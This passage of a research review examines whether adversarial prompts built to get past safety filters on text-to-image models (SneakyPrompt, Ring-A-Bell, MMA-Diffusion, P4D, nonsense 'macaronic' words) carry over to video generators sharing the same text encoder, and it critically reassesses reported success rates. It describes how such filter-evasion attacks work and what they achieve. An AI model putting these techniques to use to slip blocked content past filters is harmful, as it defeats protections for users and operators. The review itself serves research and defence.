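Most random strings have very little effect on the image. Fraser (2026) tested this in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* using Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the same CLIP encoder as AnimateDiff and LaVie. He built 200 words from English letter groups often associated with a meaning, such as "sn-" (snout, sniff) and "-oid" (humanoid, android), and generated 16 images from each. For every image, he found the most similar other image among the experiment's 5,664. A word's score is the share of its 16 images whose closest match came from the same word.

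| Kind of string | Number | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known words, such as "goblin" | 4 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Made-up words with meaningful letter groups | 200 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Random pronounceable words | 100 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Random consonants | 50 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

For the typical random pronounceable word, only one image in 16 had its closest match in the same set. This supports Hilton's doubts about gibberish in general. Words with meaningful letter groups did better on this measure than random pronounceable words, and the difference was far too large to be chance.

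Fraser credits the sound of the words. *Kiki or Bouba?* (2023) offers some independent support, showing that Stable Diffusion draws sharp objects for "kiki" and round ones for "bouba". But a simpler explanation, that the words contain familiar pieces, may account for much of the effect. Seven of the 200 words got a perfect score, and he discarded four because they contained real words, including "crashor" and "skogum", which produced forests (*skog* is Swedish for forest). He kept "crashax", which produced off-road vehicles, and "broomix", which produced cartoon characters, although they contain "crash" and "broom". Only the third word he kept, "snudgeoid", which produced robots, contains no whole word that would explain the pictures.

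An automated search can find nonsense prompts that usually produce the intended object. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Ye and colleagues recombined fragments of translations from up to 79 languages and repeatedly adjusted the prompts based on the images they produced. An object classifier found the intended object in the first image for 96% of dog prompts, 92% of car prompts, 86% of cat prompts and 70% of bird prompts. With five images per prompt, all four rates were at least 94%. The search selected these prompts for their success, so the rates don't apply to arbitrary mixtures of foreign words.

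### When the filter and the encoder disagree

If an operator tries to ban pictures of birds by blocking every prompt that contains the word "bird", the nonsense word "Uccoisegeljaros" gets past the filter but may still produce a bird. A trained classifier can also miss such words, because its tokenizer and training data differ from the generator's. *SurrogatePrompt* (2023) attributes this mismatch to the filter learning from people's judgements of what is unsafe, while the generator learns from other data.

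*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) automated an attack that exploits this gap. It replaces the words that trigger a filter with meaningless strings and searches for a version that passes and still produces a similar image. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it got past six filters in 96% of cases on average, after about 15 queries. The lowest rate was 79%, against the largest text classifier. In a harmless version of the test, where the filter blocked pictures of cats and dogs, the rate was 99%. Against DALL-E 2's undisclosed filter, it was 57%.

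*SneakyPrompt* tests its search with two different local text encoders as guides, Stable Diffusion's own and another, which bears directly on the shared-encoder hypothesis. The success rate was 100% with both, although the images were somewhat closer to the intended ones when the encoders matched. The search also received feedback from the target model and could correct for a poor guide, so this is weaker evidence of transfer than the success rate suggests.

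Later studies found much lower success rates. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *TokenProber*, checked the images by hand and found that about half of SneakyPrompt's reported successes didn't contain the blocked content. (Elsewhere the paper gives this share as 66% and as 34%.) Across three generators, five filters and three sets of prompts, SneakyPrompt succeeded only 18% of the time, and about 39% on prompts from its own original set. The retest was harder because it used only prompts that every filter had blocked. The original study also counted an image as a success if its CLIP similarity to the request passed a threshold, which can happen even when the image doesn't show the blocked content.

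*Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where SneakyPrompt worked far less often than the first results suggested. One text classifier let through 19% of its prompts, and another let through 56%. With an image filter added, 10% and 39% of the prompts, respectively, produced prohibited content in at least one of four images, according to one detector.

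Filters that check a learned representation of the prompt, rather than just its words, help only a little. In tests by Ye and colleagues, every made-up prompt got past a word list, and about 80% also got past Latent Guard, a filter that uses such a representation.

A cruder defence is to reject any word that isn't in a dictionary. Yang, Hui and colleagues suggested this themselves and noted that no filter they knew of did it. Millière had already pointed out that such a filter would also reject many proper names and typing errors. Still, both *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024) and a survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, note that added noise of this kind is easy to detect. That gives attackers a reason to prefer fluent paraphrases.

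### What other encoders should make of nonsense

Nearly all of this evidence comes from CLIP, whose training suits made-up words unusually well. CLIP learns from web captions, which contain species names, brand names and foreign words, so a rare word fragment such as "plo" can pick up a visual association directly. The results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 support this explanation.

T5's word pieces are associated only with other text. T5 was trained to fill gaps in text, which suggests that it should extract little meaning from a made-up word on its own but more from one in a sentence about nests and eggs. Google built T5's vocabulary mainly from English, with some German, French and Romanian, so fragments of Italian or Spanish may be split into pieces that carry little meaning. The multilingual umT5 should handle these fragments better. None of the experiments described here tested these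 predictions.

If the trade-off hypothesis is right, nonsense should mostly fail on language-model encoders. I expect this of strings that exploit a quirk of CLIP's tokenizer, but someone who knows the four languages behind "uccoisegeljaros" can work out what it means. A language model trained on plenty of misspellings, invented names and mixed languages may well be able to do the same. Better language understanding could then make macaronic words more effective. Millière suspected something similar after finding that some words worked on DALL-E 2 but not on the smaller DALL-E mini, though the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm it.

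The denoiser may matter more than this suggests. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) replaced the encoder's output with vectors that each represented one word and its position, without any context from the other words, and the images still followed the prompts well. If transformer-based generators rely mostly on individual words and their order, T5's ability to infer the meaning of a strange word from context may have little effect on the image.

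The newer attack studies don't isolate the encoder. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion and DreamLike. Ye and colleagues reported success rates of 65% on DALL-E 3 and 96% on ByteDance's Doubao, so macaronic words can work well outside Stable Diffusion. But these are closed services, and the rates also depend on their filters and on any rewording of the prompt. Liu and colleagues ran SneakyPrompt on DALL-E 3 with 30 prompts, and 73% produced blocked content in at least one of four images, compared with 60% for a set of prompts written by people. With a second detector, the rates were 53% and 23%. The nonsense words seem to have helped, but it is unclear by how much, given so few prompts.

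Open models with T5 do not always show the effect of T5 alone either. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine it with CLIP, as Mizutani and colleagues note, so a word that means nothing to T5 can still reach the denoiser through CLIP. Replacing one encoder with the other also changes the tokenizer, as happened when *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tried CLIP in place of T5. For made-up words, the tokenizer may matter more than the encoder.

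## What carries over from Stable Diffusion to video models with the same encoder

AnimateDiff and LaVie use the same CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder as Stable Diffusion, so they suit tests of whether attacks on image generators also work on video. One group of researchers ran existing adversarial prompts on AnimateDiff, and another moved an altered encoder from Stable Diffusion into LaVie. Both effects carried over to video, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the encoder.

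### Image attacks replayed on AnimateDiff

In *VideoEraser*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested unprotected AnimateDiff with published prompts from four attacks on image models, all aimed at producing nudity. This gave them a baseline attack success rate for evaluating a defence.

Ring-A-Bell, which searches a text encoder for token strings that carry a chosen concept, supplied three sets of 95 prompts, with lengths of 77, 38 and 16 tokens. MMA-Diffusion supplied 1,000 prompts, and P4D supplied two sets. The 151 prompts in P4D-N come from optimizing 16 random tokens. The 121 prompts in P4D-K start from an ordinary prompt and have one optimized token for every three original ones. The 142 UnlearnDiffAtk prompts target image models from which developers have tried to erase the concept.

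AnimateDiff made a 16-frame clip from each prompt, and the image classifier NudeNet scored the frames. A clip counted as a success if any frame scored above 0.6 for any of four kinds of exposed body part. Under this lenient rule, if NudeNet wrongly flagged 2% of frames at random, it would flag 28% of harmless clips (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The real error is probably smaller because neighbouring frames look alike, but Xu and colleagues don't report how often NudeNet flags harmless clips.

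Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, ran prompts from the same four attacks on unprotected image models, which allows a rough comparison.

| Prompt set | Prompts on AnimateDiff | AnimateDiff | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, 77 / 38 / 16 tokens | 95 each | 92.6 / 93.7 / 95.8% | 83.1% | 53.2% | 64.6% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 1,000 | 65.5% | 95.7% | 50.1% | 52.8% |
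| P4D-N | 151 | 78.8% | 98.7% | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| P4D-K | 121 | 57.9% | – | – | – |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 142 | 55.6% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 59.8% |

Yoon and colleagues give only one figure per model for P4D and one for Ring-A-Bell, and they don't say which P4D set they used. I have put their P4D figures in the P4D-N row because 149 successes out of 151 would give 98.7%. The length of the Ring-A-Bell prompts hardly matters on AnimateDiff, since the gap between 92.6% and 95.8% is only three prompts.

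More than half of the prompts in every set worked on AnimateDiff, so image attacks can produce the unwanted content in a video model. But the success rates differ a lot from those on Stable Diffusion 1.4, even though the two models should receive the same embeddings. On AnimateDiff, the rate is 30 points lower for MMA-Diffusion and 20 points lower for P4D-N, but higher for Ring-A-Bell. These differences must come from the denoiser, the generation settings or the way the two groups counted successes. The any-frame rule could explain some of the increase for Ring-A-Bell, but it makes the two decreases harder to explain.

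Xu and colleagues list a DreamBooth LoRA in their AnimateDiff settings, which suggests that they used a personalized version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of the original. Such a version may produce nudity more or less readily than the original, and if its makers also fine-tuned the text encoder, its embeddings would differ slightly.

The last two columns of the table show that these attacks often work on newer image models too. UnlearnDiffAtk even did slightly better on Stable Diffusion 3 than on AnimateDiff. But SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 both include CLIP ViT-L/14 alongside other encoders, so these results don't clearly show transfer to a different encoder. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) reports similar rates for Ring-A-Bell on two later image models, 58.1% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 56.3% on Infinity-8B, but it first adapted the attack to these models.

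### Did the attacks matter, or just the words?

These attacks are designed to get past a filter or bring back an erased concept, but unprotected AnimateDiff has no filter and no erased concepts. If a prompt still contains ordinary words for the content, the model may generate the content from those words alone, with the optimized tokens contributing nothing.

This is most likely for P4D-K, which starts from ordinary prompts. It could also happen with Ring-A-Bell, because a search for tokens that carry a concept may well find related words, as Yang, Bai and colleagues' search did.

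Unprotected video models with three different encoders evidently produce unsafe content when given readable prompts that ask for it directly. Xu and colleagues ran AnimateDiff on SafeSora, a set of readable but unsafe video prompts, and had GPT-4o score how unsafe each clip was. The sexual category averaged 90%. Yoon and colleagues got 75.8% for CogVideoX, which uses T5, and 51.5% for ZeroScope, a model derived from ModelScope. The two groups may have scored the clips somewhat differently.

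On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Yoon and colleagues measured success rates of 69.7% to 98.7% for the four attacks, compared with 17.8% for I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. This suggests that the adversarial prompts work better than typical risky prompts, but I2P also covers violence, self-harm and other subjects, so many of its prompts don't ask for nudity. A plain request for the same content would be a fair baseline.

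The same problem affects Xu and colleagues' test with a harmless concept. GPT-4o wrote 100 prompts about cars, and the researchers used Ring-A-Bell to make them adversarial. An object classifier recognized a vehicle in at least one frame of 78% of the clips, with garbage trucks and moving vans also counting as cars. But the original prompts were about cars too, and Xu and colleagues don't report how often those prompts produced cars without the attack, so the attack may not have made cars any more common.

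MMA-Diffusion is probably the best evidence that something other than plain wording carries over. Its prompts have to get past text filters, so they should contain fewer obvious words for the content, yet 65.5% of them worked on AnimateDiff. They also had the largest drop in success rate between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and AnimateDiff of any prompt set. This would make sense if odd tokens depend more on the details of the denoiser than ordinary words do, but a single comparison across two studies is weak evidence.

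Yoon and colleagues also found that the embeddings of Ring-A-Bell prompts were much closer to those of plain terms for nudity than the embeddings of ordinary image captions were. The attack therefore puts the concept into the embedding, as intended, but the result doesn't show whether ordinary words or odd tokens are responsible.

### An encoder altered on images and moved to video

Liu and Tan's experiment avoids the problem of wording because they changed the encoder and kept the prompts the same. They adapted a method for image models from Fuchi and Takagi's *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024). Fuchi and Takagi had pointed out that developers choose from only a few text encoders, so it might be worth erasing a concept from one encoder and reusing that encoder in other models.

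The method reverses part of normal training. Stable Diffusion's denoiser learns to predict the noise ε that training adds to a compressed image. For images of the concept to be erased, the average prediction error is

L(β) = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c_β(y\*))‖

Here z_t is the noisy image at step t, y\* is a caption that names the concept, c_β(y\*) is the caption's embedding, β stands for the encoder's weights, and ε_θ is the denoiser. Normal training lowers this error. Liu and Tan instead keep the denoiser fixed and change the encoder so that the error rises. In its simplest form, each update is

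β ← β + η ∇_β L

where η is the step size and ∇_β L is the direction in which the error grows fastest. If the images show the Eiffel Tower, each update makes the words "Eiffel Tower" a worse guide to what is in them.

Liu and Tan trained on four images made by an image generator, going through them five times in batches of two, for a total of ten updates. Their optimizer, Adam, moves a weight by roughly the step size, here 0.00001, at each update, so most weights probably changed by no more than about 0.0001. They kept the number of updates small because pushing the error higher would start to damage other concepts. Training took about 100 seconds on an RTX 3070, a consumer graphics card, and used no video.

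With the altered encoder, LaVie's clip for "a butterfly flying on the Eiffel Tower" showed only the butterfly. Using only two images left something like an electricity pylon in place of the tower.

The change also affected a similar landmark. In the clip for "a cat climbing on Tokyo Tower", the tower turned into an ordinary building. Clips of a polar bear playing drums in Times Square and of a jungle river at sunset looked unaffected. Liu and Tan show these clips as examples and give no measurements. Fuchi and Takagi used the CLIP score to measure the effect on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

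| Prompt subject | Original encoder | "Eiffel Tower" erased | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 0.256 | 0.212 | −0.044 |
| Tokyo Tower | 0.283 | 0.262 | −0.021 |
| Triumphal arch | 0.286 | 0.281 | −0.005 |

Tokyo Tower's score fell about half as much as the Eiffel Tower's, and the arch's score hardly changed. The side effect in LaVie follows the same pattern in the few clips shown.

Liu and Tan say their results contradict Fuchi and Takagi's conclusion that an erased concept turns into a similar one, but their use of generated images may explain much of the disagreement. Fuchi and Takagi used photographs for most of their tests, and the erased Eiffel Tower became some other tower. When they used generated images, as Liu and Tan did, the Eiffel Tower became a building.

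Liu and Tan say they took no measurements because there is no proper metric for unlearning. The CLIP score is a poor one, as Fuchi and Takagi acknowledge, because it rewards a method for replacing the tower with something completely unrelated. But Liu and Tan could have generated 100 clips and counted how many still showed the tower. Xu and colleagues later did much the same with an object classifier. Without such a count, we don't know how often the tower comes back when LaVie starts from different noise.

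The error L depends on Stable Diffusion's denoiser, so Liu and Tan tuned the encoder to mislead that denoiser. The tuned encoder also misled LaVie's denoiser, which was not obvious in advance. This gives the shared-encoder hypothesis some support, though less for adversarial prompts, which usually have to produce a particular concept instead of removing one.

Liu and Tan say that the method can't remove concepts that consist of movement, such as a particular dance routine, because still images don't capture them. The experiments on AnimateDiff also tested only for content visible in a single frame. Neither study therefore shows whether attacks on motion carry over.

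### Both video models inherit more than the encoder

For this test, AnimateDiff is barely a separate model from Stable Diffusion. *AnimateDiff* (Guo, Yang et al., 2023) froze Stable Diffusion's image layers and trained a motion module between them. The frozen layers, including those for cross-attention, process each frame as a separate image, and only the motion module passes information between frames. The module has no effect at the start of its training, so at that point the model is still Stable Diffusion, generating 16 separate images.

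AnimateDiff therefore processes an adversarial prompt with the same encoder as Stable Diffusion and largely the same layers that turn the prompt's embedding into a picture. The high success rates might depend on both.

LaVie differs more from Stable Diffusion. In *LAVIE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, added layers for motion and then trained the whole denoiser on videos and images together. They included images to keep the model from forgetting what Stable Diffusion had learned. When they trained on video alone, the model gradually lost the ability to draw a teddy bear, because few of the videos contained one. Joint training preserved that ability. The training changed the weights of the layers taken from Stable Diffusion, but these layers probably still respond to most embeddings in a similar way.

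ModelScope has the same problem. According to Wang and colleagues' report on it, it was also developed from Stable Diffusion, and only 0.5 billion of its 1.7 billion parameters deal with time. ZeroScope's developer started from ModelScope's weights and trained on 9,923 more clips, according to *FETV* (2023), so a prompt that worked on both models would be closer to one independent result than to two.

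The inherited layers alone can't explain why a nonsense prompt transfers, since the prompt reaches them only through the encoder. It is unclear whether sharing the encoder is enough or whether the video model also needs image layers like Stable Diffusion's. If the prompt's readable words are responsible, the video model may not need the same encoder or similar image layers. These explanations lead to the same predictions for the models tested so far, but to different predictions for other models.

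| Video model | If the shared encoder is enough | If it also takes similar image layers | If readable words are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same encoder, image layers from Stable Diffusion | Prompts work | Prompts work | Prompts work |
| Same encoder, denoiser trained from scratch | Prompts work | Prompts mostly fail | Prompts work |
| Different encoder | Prompts mostly fail | Prompts mostly fail | Prompts work |

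AnimateDiff belongs in the first row, where every explanation predicts success. LaVie is somewhere between the first and second rows.

### Controls that would separate the causes

The most direct test would be to train two video denoisers from scratch with the same design and training data, one on the frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder and one on a different encoder, and run the same prompts on both. This would be expensive, though small models that can generate a few dozen everyday objects might be enough if the attacks aimed at harmless content.

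A test that needs less compute could use AnimateDiff itself. *AnimateZero* (2023) notes that users can replace AnimateDiff's image layers with those of personalized models without retraining the motion module. Researchers could keep the original encoder and try image layers that differ increasingly from Stable Diffusion's. If the adversarial prompts' success rate fell as the difference grew, the image layers would affect whether the prompts work. If the rate stayed the same, the result would be less informative, since all of these models are derived from Stable Diffusion.

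Experiments also need a separate control for the prompt's wording. For an attack meant to produce cars, researchers could test each prompt as published, with only its ordinary words, and with its optimized tokens replaced by random ones. They would also need to give every model a plain request for a car, because a model that seldom draws cars would otherwise seem resistant to the attack. They would credit the optimized tokens only with successes beyond what the ordinary words achieve.

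Xu and colleagues had the models for part of this work. Their appendix covers LaVie, ModelScope, ZeroScope and CogVideoX, but only with plain requests for a chain saw or a French horn, and no attacks. The classifier's average confidence that an unprotected model had drawn the requested object was as follows:

| Model | Text encoder | Chain saw | French horn |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 55.4% | 64.9% |
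| ModelScope | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 54.6% | 53.7% |
| ZeroScope | CLIP ViT-H/14, from ModelScope | 54.6% | 40.4% |
| CogVideoX | T5 | 64.0% | 69.5% |

These figures could serve as a baseline of plain requests for an attack on the same objects. They don't show whether adversarial prompts transfer, because any competent video model should be able to follow plain requests, whatever its encoder.

Xu and colleagues explain their focus on AnimateDiff partly by limited computing resources, but their own timings show that LaVie is faster, taking 1.12 seconds per frame on one A6000 graphics card compared with 3.58 for AnimateDiff. Running all 1,699 adversarial prompts at 16 frames each would take about 8.5 hours on LaVie and 27 hours on AnimateDiff. CogVideoX would need almost eight days because its clips have 50 frames and each frame takes longer. A run on LaVie would at least have shown whether the attacks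 get weaker once the image layers have changed. A run on ModelScope, which would take about as long, would have shown how well they work against a different CLIP encoder.

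## One attack, four video models, three kinds of encoder

Xu and colleagues ran adversarial prompts only on AnimateDiff, so they couldn't compare encoders. Li and colleagues attacked four video models in *T2VAttack* (December 2025). They took the five-character attack previously used on Stable Diffusion and ran it against each model's own text encoder: CLIP in ModelScope, T5 in CogVideoX and Open-Sora, and a Llama language model in HunyuanVideo. It did little damage to any of them. Adding a single word to the prompt, chosen by checking the finished videos, made all four models perform much worse.

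### Prompts, scores and clips

The prompts are all harmless. One set of 105, such as "a koala bear playing piano in the forest", tests whether the video matches the prompt. Another 52, such as "a dog running happily", test motion. Li and colleagues started from VBench, a standard test for video models, added prompts written by GPT-4o, and kept those that all four models handled well. The models' average scores for matching the prompt range from 66 to 74 out of 100 on VBench's own prompts and from 80 to 83 on the selected ones.

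This match score is the similarity between the video and the original prompt, computed by a model that compares videos with text. Li and colleagues rescale raw similarities of 0 to 0.364 to a range of 0 to 100, so 10 points correspond to a raw difference of about 0.036. The motion score depends on how far things move from one frame to the next.

Because the prompts were chosen for their high scores, some of those scores were probably due to luck, and a second round of videos would tend to score slightly lower even without an attack. A drop of two or three points therefore means little unless a trivial change to the prompt causes a smaller drop.

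The clips last two seconds and have 16 or 49 frames. The paper gives their size as 720 × 480 pixels for ModelScope and 256 × 256 for CogVideoX, but these entries may be swapped, because Wang and colleagues trained ModelScope at 256 × 256. Low resolution doesn't seem to distort the match score, since unattacked HunyuanVideo clips scored between 81 and 83 at every size from 320 × 240 to 720 × 480. These checks don't show whether the attacks work equally well on longer or sharper videos.

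### Five characters do about as much damage as a missing "a"

Li and colleagues ran all three searches from the original attack against each model's encoder.

| Model | Encoder | Match score before | Drop, greedy | Drop, genetic | Drop, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | CLIP | 81.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| CogVideoX | T5 | 79.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Open-Sora | T5 | 80.1 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
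| HunyuanVideo | Llama | 83.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In another experiment, deleting the first word of the prompt, usually "a" or "an", lowered ModelScope's score by 2.4 points, and making the first word trade places with another lowered it by 3.3. The optimized attack on CLIP did no more harm than these simple edits. The results don't include a test with five random characters, so some or all of the damage may come from changing the prompt in any way, rather than from the optimization.

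The original attack looked much stronger. *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) reports that genetic search lowered the CLIP score from 0.277 to 0.203 on 20 prompts, with 10 images for each. Five random characters lowered it only to 0.271. On Li and colleagues' scale, the genetic attack would have lowered the score by about 20 points, though the two scores come from different models and are only roughly comparable.

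In Xia and colleagues' larger retest on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attack caused drops equivalent to at most 6 points on short prompts and 1.4 on long ones. The video results are in that range, so they don't show that video models resist the attack better than image models. The attack may have been weak from the start, and the 20 prompts in the original test may have been unusually easy to disrupt.

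The attack's best result is 3.3 points against the model with a CLIP encoder, 2.8 and 2.4 against the two with T5, and 0.8 against the one with Llama. The trade-off hypothesis predicts this order for odd tokens, but the evidence is weak because the gaps are small and, with genetic search, Open-Sora loses less than HunyuanVideo. A prompt rewriter may also have helped HunyuanVideo, and Li and colleagues attribute its robustness to the rewriter.

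The attack on HunyuanVideo did not target its second encoder, CLIP, which supplies a summary vector of the prompt. This probably made little difference. *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers* (Starodubcev, Pakhomov et al., 2026) found that such vectors normally contribute little to the output, because most of the prompt's information reaches the denoiser through attention.

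The motion scores are even less consistent. The attack lowered motion in CogVideoX by 5.1 to 6.7 points but raised it in Open-Sora by 1.4 to 4.3, although both models use T5. It also raised motion in HunyuanVideo by 1.4 to 4.2 points. In ModelScope, motion fell by 0 to 5.4 points, depending on the search.

The closest the study comes to testing a shared encoder is its comparison of the two T5 models, CogVideoX and Open-Sora. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies CogVideoX's encoder as T5-XXL. If Open-Sora uses the same weights and processes prompts in the same way, greedy search should find the same five-character suffixes for both models, because the search depends only on the encoder. But the average similarity between changed and original prompts differs slightly (0.92 for CogVideoX and 0.93 for Open-Sora), so at least some of the suffixes were different.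 The opposite effects on motion could come from the suffixes, the denoisers or chance.

### Equal movement, unequal damage

The searches did move ModelScope's embeddings, so a failure to move them doesn't explain the weak results on that model. Li and colleagues established this by measuring cosine displacement, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings. They also used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether the prompts whose embeddings moved furthest lost the most points. The correlation is 1 if ranking the prompts by displacement and by points lost gives the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

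| How the attack chose its addition | Average displacement | Average drop in match score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five characters, greedy | 0.23 | 3.3 | 0.08 |
| Five characters, genetic | 0.26 | 2.6 | 0.01 |
| Five characters, gradient descent | 0.14 | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| One word, chosen by checking videos | 0.21 | 25.1 | – |

The added word moved the embedding about as far as the five characters did, but it lowered the match score roughly eight times as much as the best five-character search did. Among the five-character prompts, there was no sign that moving the embedding farther did more harm.

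With 105 prompts, a correlation of 0.08 has a margin of error of about 0.19 either way, so a weak link between displacement and damage is still possible. The correlations may also be low because there was little real damage to explain. If most of a three-point drop is noise, displacement can't correlate strongly with it.

The safest conclusion is that displacements of around 0.2 are a very poor guide to how badly ModelScope's videos are damaged. Very large displacements, like the 0.8 or so that CAHS-Attack reached on short prompts, may be a better guide, but that attack's misspellings might have spoiled the images however much the cosine changed.

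#### A direction the denoiser ignores

A small linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose a token's vector is (4, 0, 0) and the denoiser uses only the first two numbers. Two attacks each change the vector by 3 units, in different directions.

| | Vector from the encoder | Cosine with the original | What the denoiser uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 0, 0) | 1.00 | (4, 0) |
| Change A | (4, 3, 0) | 0.80 | (4, 3) |
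| Change B | (4, 0, 3) | 0.80 | (4, 0) |

Both new vectors have length √(16 + 9) = 5, so both cosines are 16/(4 × 5) = 0.80 and both displacements are 0.20. A search that uses only the cosine therefore scores the two changes equally, even though change A gives the denoiser different information and change B has no effect on the video.

In a model with cross-attention, such as ModelScope, two matrices in each layer turn a token's vector c into a key and a value, W_K·c and W_V·c. If an attack adds δ to the vector, the key changes by W_K·δ and the value by W_V·δ. δ has no effect on the denoiser if both products are zero in every layer. More often, the products will probably be small for some directions of δ and large for others. An attacker who has only the encoder can't tell which directions matter, because the matrices are part of the denoiser.

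The way video models usually generate clips widens the gap between A and B. At each step, the model predicts the direction from noise to video twice, once with the prompt's embedding c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

v = v(∅) + s·(v(c) − v(∅))

*Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* gives this formula for both CogVideoX and Wan. With s = 6, any effect of A on v(c) becomes six times as large, while B still has no effect.

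Real denoisers seem to leave much of their input unused. In *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed up to two-thirds of the numbers in the vectors that steer several image generators, with little loss of quality. In generators steered by a class label such as "goldfish", the vectors of different classes had cosine similarities above 0.99, so a change of less than 0.01 in cosine similarity can change the whole subject of an image. These generators take labels, poses or other inputs instead of written prompts, so the figures may not apply to text encoders.

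#### Filler vectors in ModelScope

For CLIP models, the ignored directions may lie in the vectors of filler tokens. When the prompt is short, most of the vectors that a suffix can change belong to these tokens, so a cosine computed over all 77 vectors can fall a long way even if only the filler vectors change.

In *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) blocked some of these vectors in Stable Diffusion before they reached the denoiser. Blocking the vectors of the prompt's own words changed the image a lot, while blocking the same number of filler vectors had a negligible effect. *Padding Tone* (2025) also found that Stable Diffusion 2 ignores filler tokens. ModelScope's image layers come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, so its denoiser may well ignore them too.

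This would explain a large displacement with little damage, but only for models of this type. *Padding Tone* also found that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which have joint attention, can use filler tokens while generating the image. CogVideoX also has joint attention, yet the five-character attack had little effect on it.

Even though a suffix comes last, its own vectors can evidently matter a great deal if the attacker finds the right ones. When Li and colleagues ended the prompt with a real word chosen by its effect on the video, ModelScope's score fell by 20.0 points.

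The decoupling should also be less of a problem for attackers who aim for a particular embedding, because an exact match to the target includes the directions that affect the denoiser's output. An attack that only moves the embedding away from the original can move it entirely in directions that don't affect the output. Partial success remains ambiguous, since an embedding with a cosine of 0.9 to its target may match mostly in those same directions. Li and colleagues' results therefore don't rule out targeted attacks on the encoder.

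### Letting the video guide the search

Li and colleagues' own attacks generate a video for every candidate prompt. One deletes each word in turn to find those that affect the score most, then replaces up to three words with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. The other draws 64 words at random from a list of 74,495, tries each one in front of the prompt, and keeps the one whose video scores worst. A variant then misspells that word.

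| Model | Encoder | Drop in match: synonyms | Drop in match: added word | Drop in match: misspelled word | Motion score: before and after added word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | CLIP | 24.4 | 25.1 | 19.8 | 45.2 → 3.4 |
| CogVideoX | T5 | 27.1 | 24.7 | 17.5 | 83.6 → 20.7 |
| Open-Sora | T5 | 25.6 | 30.1 | 19.7 | 67.9 → 5.5 |
| HunyuanVideo | Llama | 24.2 | 21.4 | 15.9 | 72.1 → 42.2 |

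Encoder type does little to predict these results. Adding a word lowered the scores of the two T5 models by 24.7 and 30.1 points. The gap between those drops is larger than the gap between CogVideoX, one of the T5 models, and ModelScope, which uses CLIP. HunyuanVideo had the smallest drop in every column, but it differs from the other models in more than its encoder.

#### Trying 64 words

The contrast between 25.1 and 3.3 points overstates the value of guiding the search by video, because the two methods had different numbers of tries. The five-character search generates no videos until it has chosen its suffix. The word search keeps the lowest-scoring of 64 videos, using the same score that Li and colleagues report. Even if every word had the same effect on average, that video would score below the typical one.

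They also ran the search on ModelScope with fewer candidate words. The score fell by 11.9 points with 8 words, 16.7 with 16, 20.3 with 32 and 25.1 with 64, so each doubling adds about 4.4 points. Extrapolating crudely back to a single word gives a drop of roughly zero, which suggests that a random word usually has little effect and that most of the damage comes from having many words to choose from.

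Even without an attack, *VARI* (2026) reports, rewording a prompt while keeping its meaning can alter how many objects appear in a video, where they are and what they do. Its experiments start from the same noise for each wording, which removes one source of chance differences. A fairer version of Li and colleagues' comparison would do the same and give both methods equal numbers of tries. It could, for instance, take the 64 suffixes with the lowest cosines, generate a video for each and keep the worst. If the score still fell by only a few points, the encoder-only method would really be searching in the wrong directions.

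#### Synonyms that change the meaning

The synonym attack lowered the match score by almost the same amount on all four models, between 24.2 and 27.1 points. But the search stops once the score falls below 50, and the final scores averaged 53 to 59. Using the same stopping point for every model tends to produce similar drops. On ModelScope, lowering the limit to 30 increased the drop from 24.4 to 29.4 points, and raising it to 70 reduced the drop to 17.4. The number of words the attack had to change before a model's score fell below 50 would be a better measure of that model's weakness.

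Some of the synonyms are also wrong. In one HunyuanVideo example, the search replaced "panda" with "ailurus", the red panda's genus name. If the encoder represents that word correctly, the model could generate a red panda, which would match the changed prompt. But the video would probably score lower because the score compares it with the original prompt, which asked for a panda. In another example, the search replaced "boxing" with "package", which produced the phrase "package with another kangaroo".

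This matters for the trade-off hypothesis because a model that understands language better could show a larger drop without being less reliable. The added words pose a similar problem. If a request for a squirrel eating a burger starts with "bouillabaisse", a bowl of fish soup in the video isn't obviously a mistake, but Li and colleagues count any such departure from the original prompt as damage.

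#### Motion

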